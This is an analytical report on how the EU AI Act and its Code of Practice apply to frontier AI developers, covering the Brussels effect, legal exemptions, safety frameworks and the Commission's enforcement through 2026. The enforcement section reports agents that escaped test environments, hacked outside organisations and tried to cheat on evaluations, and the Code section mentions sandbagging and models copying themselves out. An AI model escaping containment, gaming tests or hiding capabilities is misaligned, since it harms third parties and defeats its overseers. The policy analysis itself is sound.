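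OpenAI's account of the risks it addresses reflects both European and Californian rules. It lists harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and California's law does not. Its description of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, the same figures as in California's law. On paper, a user in Brazil therefore gets a model that OpenAI has assessed against a combined list. The European addition is still limited, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not set risk levels for it as it has for cyberattacks.

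Other parts of OpenAI's approach apply only in Europe. For models "subject to the EU AI Act", OpenAI promises to update its report if the grounds for calling the risks acceptable have materially weakened. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while another company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI uses one method to assess risk but keeps some of the follow-up and accountability separate.

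Anthropic also has one compliance framework, which it published for California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Its announcement lists cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not manipulation. California's law or Anthropic's earlier policies explain that list at least as well as the Code does.

The main difficulty in crediting the EU for developers' safety frameworks is that some developers had them before the EU's rules existed. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) dates the company's Preparedness Framework to 2023. Anthropic wrote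 that the frameworks in the EU Code "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the EU adopted a practice that American developers had already begun. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* lists passages from the existing documents of more than a dozen companies that match safety measures in the Code's third draft. CSIS calls the process a "coevolution" between governments and companies.

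The law may still have made companies do more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

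A law can also matter by keeping developers from dropping commitments they have already made. Anthropic supported California's law partly because it stops companies from doing this quietly as models improve or competition grows. An EU duty could have the same effect, even if nothing visibly changed. Outside Europe, though, the effect would last only as long as the developer found it cheaper to keep one practice for everyone.

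### Launches that Europe got late or not at all

Companies do hold products back from Europe, but the best-known cases involve other laws:

- **Google's Bard.** Google opened its chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about how Bard complied with the GDPR, and Google launched it in Europe that July.
- **Apple Intelligence.** In June 2024 Apple said that it would hold back this set of AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. European iPhone users got most of the features in spring 2025.
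- **Meta's multimodal Llama models.** In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU. The main dispute was over the GDPR and the use of Europeans' posts for training. Meta's licence later barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using these models directly, although Europeans could still use products that others built on them.

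These cases show that companies can delay a European launch even when they have many customers there. During the delay, users elsewhere have a product that European law may not have changed at all. Two of the three delays ended within a year, which suggests that Google and Apple thought the market was worth the trouble. The Llama licence is a more worrying precedent for safety rules, since a company can exclude Europeans in a model's licence while anyone else can download it. None of the three cases involved the duties on systemic risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how a developer would respond to an expensive duty of that kind.

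A government can also keep a model out of Europe. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. European users lost access, but not because of EU law. Bradford's theory assumes that companies decide whether to serve Europe. If Washington decides for them, the EU loses its leverage over the models that the US government considers most dangerous.

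### The dispute over how strong the effect is

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected the draft Act to have only a limited Brussels effect. He thought manufacturers of products containing AI would follow EU rules worldwide because running two production lines is expensive. Platforms such as LinkedIn would do the same because their algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users. But a company that builds separate hiring software for each client could follow the rules only in Europe, since "code is far more flexible" than a conveyor belt. It might keep logs everywhere, because they are cheap and useful once it has built the system, but skip expensive human oversight where nobody required it.

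Engler wrote before the Act had duties for general-purpose models, and a frontier model falls between his categories. Its weights resemble LinkedIn's algorithms, since one expensive system serves everyone, while the filters and procedures around them resemble the hiring software. His argument therefore supports a strong effect for duties that concern the weights and a weak one for duties that concern the filters and procedures.

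The more recent sceptics mostly discuss other governments. Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for privacy, because many countries want their own language models and because the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA found that few countries were copying the Act. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar laws, but both drafts had stalled. South Korea had borrowed the EU's language about risk but set a maximum fine of about €21,000. This is strong evidence against a wide de jure effect in the Act's first years. It is less informative about what companies do, and Bologa accepts that a few technology giants might still find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications.

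Those who see a revival of the Brussels Effect point to new Thomson Reuters Foundation research that sampled almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and the largest group of these is American, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) restates the finding as nearly half the companies citing the Act having no legal obligation to follow it.

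That is a much stronger claim, and a foreign headquarters does not establish it. An American company that sells in Europe and cites the Act may simply be describing a law that binds it. The figure also covers only companies that mention the Act, not all 3,000, and a company can mention a law without following it outside Europe. Few of the companies in such a large sample can be frontier developers. The research shows that foreign companies have noticed the Act, which is necessary for a de facto effect but far from sufficient.

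The sceptics have the stronger argument about other governments. The evidence on frontier developers supports neither a general revival nor a general failure of the Brussels effect. OpenAI's combined framework is stronger evidence of a de facto effect than the survey, but it also shows how easily a company can specify that some parts apply only in Europe.

### How to tell EU influence from other causes

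If a developer follows the same practices everywhere, the cause could be the EU, California or the developer's own policy. Some comparisons would help show which.

Google DeepMind issued a new version of its safety framework after the Code appeared in July 2025 and before California's governor signed the state's law in late September. The new version, dated 22 September in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks. California's law does not list manipulation, so the Code is a more likely cause. But Google DeepMind had also done its own research on manipulation, so the timing alone does not show that the Code led to the change.

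Model size offers a cleaner test. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, ten times the EU's threshold. Researchers could check whether developers evaluate and protect models between the two thresholds the same way outside Europe as in it. If they do, California's law is probably not the reason. If the same developers also protected comparable models less before the Code, voluntary practice is probably not the reason either.

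Outsiders could also test deployment safeguards by sending the same dangerous requests from accounts in Germany, California and a country with neither law. Weaker refusals in the country with neither law would show that the developer limits its full safeguards to places that require them. Identical refusals would be harder to interpret, because a company that fears misuse might run the same filters even if no law required them.

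The most informative evidence may come when a rule changes. If the EU relaxed a duty that no American state imposed, and developers then dropped the practice worldwide, the European rule was probably why they had kept it. If they continued the practice, they either valued it for its own sake or found it too expensive to remove. Internal records of why a company adopted a measure would help distinguish these explanations, and the Commission can request documents that outside researchers cannot.

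## How well product-safety law fits catastrophic risk

Even a duty that developers follow worldwide achieves little if it doesn't address catastrophic risk. The AI Act's basic design comes from EU product-safety law, which developed around things like machinery, toys and medical devices. The EU had legal reasons for this choice. It can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, as Almada and Radu explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis by itself. Its most general available power was to harmonise rules for the single market, so legislators wrote a law about what companies may put on that market.

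### From essential requirement to recall

Under EU product-safety law, legislators first write essential requirements, which describe a result, such as that an electric kettle must not electrocute anyone. Private standards bodies then draft harmonised standards that supply the technical details, such as the thickness of the kettle's insulation.

Before selling a kettle, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which means testing the design against the requirements and documenting the result. Manufacturers of most products do this themselves. For riskier products, such as many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the work. The manufacturer then adds the CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the EU. National authorities watch the market afterwards and can order a repair, a withdrawal or a recall.

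The Act follows this sequence closely for high-risk AI systems, although the standards have come late. Providers usually assess their own systems, monitor them once they are on sale, and face fines or loss of market access if they fail to correct a risk.

### Where a frontier model differs from a kettle

Unlike a kettle, a frontier model may change over time and be used in ways nobody foresaw. Its faults may not show up in tests or complaints, and it may cause harm before customers start using it.

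A developer can change a model after testing it, by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They think this fails for agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. One of their examples is a vending machine that Anthropic let its model Claude run. The first attempt lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but that success did not carry over to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

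Under product law, a product must also be safe for its intended purpose and for misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Responsibility can't simply pass to a company that adapts the model for a particular job because, as Almada and Radu point out, that company may be unable to make technical changes to it. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also open to interpretation. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* cites OpenAI's argument in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was, among other things, an unforeseeable use for which the company was not responsible.

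Measurement is harder still. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In product safety, according to Almada and Radu, this is a simple multiplication:

risk = probability × severity

A kettle manufacturer can estimate the probability from tests and returned kettles. Nobody can do that for an event that has never happened. If n independent trials pass without a catastrophe, the highest probability per trial that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

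(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this gives p ≈ 3/n. If twenty similar frontier models each ran for a year without causing a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 14% per model per year. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and by then the models would be very different. Developers therefore test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and then use judgement to estimate the likely harm.

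Finally, a frontier model can do damage before anyone buys it. Thieves can steal the weights while the model is still in training. An agent with access to its developer's computers could sabotage them or copy itself elsewhere. Developers can also use a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before release. Researchers worry most about the internal use of AI to design and train its own successors, since capabilities might then grow faster than people can check them.

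Market sanctions do not help much when a model's weights have been stolen, because no authority can recall them. They also do not help much when a company never meant to sell the model, because a sales ban is then no threat.

### The exemptions for research and national security

Whether the Act covers these earlier dangers depends on a few sentences, which the July 2026 amendments did not change. The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

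Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. According to recital 25 in the Act's preamble, the law should not undermine research and development. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The scope of the exclusion became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents got out of developers' test environments and attacked outside systems.

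Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company cannot use this exclusion for a model that it also intends to sell. The difficult case is a system that a company builds only to do AI research in-house.

Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates laboratory work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year from scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Building a system that improves the company's training methods would be product development, and the Act would apply once the system was in service. The analogy is imperfect because some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a general finding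 about learning may end up in next year's product.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that the research exemption in Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not publishing it, so a researcher who uploads a model alongside a paper may lose the exemption. It also notes that some commentators would count the work of certain corporate research units as science. An exemption meant to protect universities could therefore cover a company's private research system but not a model uploaded by a doctoral student.

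Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to both the public and an army still has duties for the commercial product, but a government that builds a model only for its own forces has none. The AI Office could not change this by reinterpreting the exclusion, because defence and national security remain the responsibility of the member states.

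### The internal deployment gap

The Act has no article on internal deployment. Recital 97 comes closest, but courts can use it only to interpret the articles, not to override them. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it then says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its December 2024 Q&A, the European Commission reads the two sentences together to mean that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

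Losing the exemption does not automatically bring a model under the Act, however, because the duties for models begin when a provider places one on the market. Pistillo offers an argument for why internal use can count:

1. A developer rarely uses a bare model. It builds the model into a larger system, often an agent, and the European Commission considers that an agent will typically be an AI system under the Act.
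2. Supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union" is one of the ways of putting it into service.
3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

If this is right, the duties apply from the first day of internal deployment. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, presumably within recital 97's limits.

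The argument is weakest for the most important companies, because it requires a link to the Union and most frontier developers do their research in America or China. Pistillo suggests that staff in a European office could provide that link by using the system or its output, but a developer that wanted to avoid the Act could keep the model away from those staff. The third step also rests on a recital. The article on the Act's scope covers systems that are put into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market.

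Pistillo concludes that it is an open question whether EU law covers models a company uses only internally. The case for coverage is weak if the company uses the model only outside Europe and never sells it there. California's law, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

### How the model chapter departs from the template

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models still ties duties to placing a product on the market, but it changes much of the rest of the product-safety approach. It classifies models by their capabilities, so nobody has to identify their purpose. Models need no CE mark or assessment by a notified body. The Commission supervises providers directly, and providers must keep assessing and reducing risk for as long as a model is available. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development,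 so a company that plans to sell a model in Europe has a reason to deal with them early.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. It resembles the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, but the think tank interface (2025) emphasises that the Code is tied to binding law, backed by fines and market restrictions.

### The Code's safety and security chapter

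The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory begins with a safety framework, which must describe the levels of risk the company will accept, the safeguards each level requires, and who is responsible for what. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. The company reviews the framework at least once a year after release and logs every change.

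**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must examine the four risks described earlier, which include biological weapons and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code mentions models that create or improve other AI as a possible cause. The Code's list partly addresses the Elcano Royal Institute's finding that the Act covers bioweapons and deliberately built rogue AI only through its general duties on systemic risk. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how it could lead to harm.

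Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it has detected a test. The company then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It may use numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

For each named risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It explains which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and adds a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary restrict or withdraw it. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include the company's own use, so on paper a signatory has promised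 not to deploy an unacceptably dangerous model even internally.

Independent evaluators should also test the model, except, as described earlier, when it is similar to a safe model or when the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Where appropriate, evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards and can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They cannot veto the company's decision, and the company only has to report whether and how their findings informed it.

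The Code's security duties require every company to plan for non-state attackers roughly equivalent to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but a company must plan for one only if it falls under "other expected threat actors". That leaves room for companies to be too optimistic about the attackers most likely to want frontier weights. The security duties end once a company publishes a model's weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

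**Reporting to the AI Office.** In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would lead it to revise that judgment. The report includes test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its scores. The company must also describe how it has used the model to develop other models.

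After its initial report on an incident, the company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial report is due within five days if the weights are stolen or a model copies itself out of the company's systems. The company must also track near misses, since these may show that its earlier judgement was wrong.

### One model from training to release

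Suppose a Californian company has signed the Code and already sells models in Europe. It starts training a new model in week 0, knowing the run will pass 10^25 FLOPs. Its engineers begin using the model internally in week 16, and the company releases it in Europe in week 40.

| Time | What the company does | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By week 2 | Notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold | The Act |
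| By week 6 | Approves its framework, then gives it to the AI Office within five business days | The Code |
| Weeks 0 to 16, training | Runs quick tests at points set in advance and protects the unreleased weights | The Code; Article 2(8) makes the Act's force doubtful |
| Weeks 16 to 40, internal use | Continues only if it judges the risks acceptable | The Code; disputed under the Act |
| Before week 40 | Completes the full assessment, usually giving evaluators at least 20 business days | The Code, as a way of meeting Article 55 |
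| Week 40, European release | Submits the Model Report, or a short version with the rest up to 15 business days later | The Act's duties now clearly apply |
| After release | Monitors the model, reports incidents and normally updates the report every six months | The Act and the Code |

The full report is thus due 38 weeks after the notification, by which time the company has been using the model internally for 24 weeks. During this time, the AI Office knows that the model exists and has the company's general framework, but not its detailed case that this particular model is safe.

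Suppose the company decides in week 40 to keep the model for itself. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so the company could argue that it never became this model's provider and owed nothing under the Act. The Code would still require the company's framework to take account of models it is developing or using. The report on any model it sells in Europe must also outline how it plans to improve that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office might therefore learn something about the unreleased model, but only because the company had signed the Code and had other products in Europe.

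### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, the developer defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, picks the outside evaluators and decides whether the result is good enough. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. Almada and Radu raised a similar concern about the Act's rules for high-risk systems, whose abstract wording leaves providers to decide what the law means in practice. Researchers gave the companies' frameworks low grades in 2025, which adds to these concerns.

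Defenders reply that a company has to commit itself before it knows the result. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers set in advance remove a company's discretion around the time of release, and that published summaries let outsiders check its reasoning. If a company ignores its own framework, the AI Office can also use the document as evidence, comparing it with what the company did.

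This reply works better against companies that break their promises than against those that make weak ones. Suppose two companies each have a model that triples a novice's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen. The first promised not to release any model that more than doubled that chance, so if it releases this one, the case against it is easy. The second set its limit at five times, so its release breaks no promise, and the AI Office would have to prove that the limit itself was too lax. The company with the stricter limit faces the greater legal risk, which gives every company a reason to set lenient or vague limits.

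The AI Office has one way to counter this. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. The Office receives the frameworks unredacted and can compare them. It could treat the strictest credible tier in the industry as a benchmark and ask other signatories to justify anything looser. How much self-assessment achieves will depend on whether officials have the expertise and confidence to do this.

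### What the missing standards mean

Most manufacturers of ordinary products also assess their own compliance, but an inspector who doubts that a kettle is safe can check it against a standard. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had still not requested one.

Since the Code gives no presumption of compliance, a signatory could follow it fully and still be found to have inadequate measures. A company that hasn't signed the Code has even less to cite in its defence. The uncertainty also affects the Commission, which would have to defend its own reading of words like "adequate" if a developer challenged a fine in court.

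The lack of standards has some advantages for safety. The AI Office can raise its expectations as testing improves, whereas a standard written now might keep today's tests in place for years. Standards bodies mostly write down what engineers have learned from experience, including past failures, and engineers have little experience of loss of control. Almada and Radu add that these bodies work in technical language and seldom admit the general public, so an early standard might only record what industry already does.

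The case for waiting is weaker for security. Encryption, access control and background checks are established practices, and the Code already lists specific measures for each. A standard for protecting model weights could probably come years before one for detecting a model that deceives its testers.

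## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026 by sending written questions to more than 30 companies. By early December it had not yet opened formal proceedings, but it was reportedly preparing them against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### From a question to a ban

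*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over providers. The table lists these powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Demand documentation and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
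| Required measures | Tell the provider to meet its basic duties or reduce a systemic risk | For a systemic risk, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Market restriction | Tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider breaks the rules, or refuses to cooperate, intentionally or negligently |

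*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating models, lets the European Commission ask for the same access as the company's own employees, including access to the weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, because the company could otherwise see the test questions and train its model to pass them.

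Article 93 lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, request that a provider restrict a model on the European market, and the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, which Article 93 contradicts, and that its powers end with fines, which is true of Article 93 requests but not of interim measures. He also doubted that a restriction would matter if the model remained available on the internet, and he is probably right about models that anyone can download.

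If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also close the case by making the offer binding. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies settle without a finding that they broke the law. Safety advocates might gain more from a binding commitment than from a fine, because a company could promise to change how it develops models everywhere.

### What a fine would cost

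The maximum fine F depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

F = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a higher turnover. Lawfare puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, which at 3% implies a turnover of more than €300 billion.

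The maximum fine is about eleven days of Alphabet's sales. For a fast-growing company, it is a smaller share of current revenue because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the maximum fine is 1% of its current revenue.

A first fine would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made in the Code of Practice. If Alphabet saw a 10% chance of a fine at a third of its maximum, or about €3 billion, the expected cost would be €300 million. On financial grounds alone, it should spend up to that much to avoid the fine. A safety measure that cost more, perhaps by delaying a major launch for months, would need another justification, such as the company's reputation or its own concern about the danger.

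Developers can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 101 caps this fine at 3% of turnover, the same limit as for other breaches, although Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1%.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including an information request, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. A company therefore gains little by stalling, but cases can be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against other large platforms, but according to Lawfare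 none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. Now it expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

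More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a smaller group of selected developers of the most advanced models. It cites Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission sent the basic questions to many companies and the security questions to only a few.

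Within a month of gaining this compulsory power, the Office used it to send requests to developers on three continents, though a request is not an accusation. If Chinese developers were among the recipients, they must now explain how they comply, although none has signed the Code.

### The agents that got out

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on their evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a setup error had given these models internet access, although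 Anthropic had told them they were in a closed simulation.

A fine requires intent or negligence, so the difference between the two cases could matter. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that the company had considered secure, so the Commission would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the breakout. Anthropic left its environment open by mistake, which looks more like ordinary carelessness.

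The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it could compel them to answer, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Another incident emerged around the start of September, when OpenAI's models targeted a German website. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

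Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews, reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. They asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. In late November Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about the incidents.

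On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This was still the case on 6 December.

News reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had said since October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies. But the Commission can send a request to a company it does not suspect of anything, whereas it opens formal proceedings with a view to a possible fine.

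### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic depends on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies were running tests.

On the narrow reading, the exemption covers both companies' tests. A test that fails is still a test, and other laws, such as those on computer crime, deal with the damage. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company chose to run its test on real organisations.

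Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejects this reading. He told MLex that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. An escaped agent does act on real systems, but the rule on real-world conditions seems to have been written for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident poorly.

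The Commission has suggested a different route. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. That reading relies on the disputed argument about internal deployment described in the previous section. The argument may not apply to these tests, because Pistillo thinks that research and testing before a model enters internal use arguably fall outside the Act.

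The Commission has a better argument about risk assessment, because Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Pistillo also distinguishes the debate over internal deployment from a provider's pre-release duties for a model that the Act covers. The Commission could ask whether a company that sells the model in Europe had properly assessed the chance of the model escaping during testing, without having to regulate the test itself. This argument would not work for a model that the company never sells in Europe.

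The outcome may depend as much on the facts as on the legal theory. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while Stan writes that they included Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exemption would hardly protect OpenAI. Both companies also disclosed the breaches before 2 August 2026, when the duties already applied to new models but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can impose fines for breaches that occurred before that date.

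If the narrow reading prevails, EU law will not cover the stage at which these accidents happened, and a company can prolong its exemption by keeping a model in testing longer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says the Act would then need updating. Until that happened, advocates working through Brussels would have to rely on companies' promises in the Code or on laws elsewhere.

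If the broader reading is accepted, EU law would impose a duty that is very likely to spread beyond the EU. Better containment in a Californian laboratory would protect people everywhere, as better security for model weights would, so the main uncertainty would be whether the Commission can enforce the duty.

The broader reading could also discourage companies from searching carefully for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then published them, and under this reading that could lead to a large fine. The Commission could reduce this problem by fining companies much less for accidents they report promptly than for accidents they hide.

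Lagodinsky wants the Commission to say now how it interprets the exemption, because deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". A formal decision against either company would make the Commission's view clear, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

### Who does the checking

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A few days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These numbers are close enough that they may describe the same team, so adding them together could count the same people twice.

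Forty people are not many for this work. If about ten companies build models in the top tier, as The Future Society estimated in 2023, the unit has about four officials for each. They have to read the company's framework and reports, follow up on its incidents and prepare any evaluation. A shortage of evaluators would also weaken the Commission's power to demand that a company reduce a systemic risk, because it can do so only after an evaluation.

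Axel Voss, a German MEP, called the Office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), when it had about 85 staff and he wanted more than 200. It has since grown by about two thirds but is still well short of his target. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is about four times the size of the current safety unit.

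The staff's skills are more encouraging. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which the OpenAI and Anthropic cases require. The Office can also call on a lead scientific adviser and the 60 experts on its scientific panel. Hiring outside evaluators may be harder, because the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months. Many of the people who know frontier models best have probably worked for the companies that build them, and Lawfare says there are few qualified evaluators.

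Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work testing frontier models, started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it act like a start-up within government. But the institute is not a regulator and, unlike the AI Office, cannot fine a developer that refuses to cooperate.

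For now, the Office depends mostly on what companies tell it. It rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied, which suggests that officials read such material critically, but they can't question a company about a problem that nobody has mentioned. Employees can, however, report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff. In an evaluation, officials could also check for themselves whether a test environment is secure, because the implementing regulation allows access to the infrastructure that hosts a model.

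## How European rules are delayed and weakened

On 24 July 2026, nine days before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems by at least a year but left the main duties on frontier developers in place.

### Who can weaken a rule

| Method | Who can use it | How visible it is |
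| --- | --- | --- |
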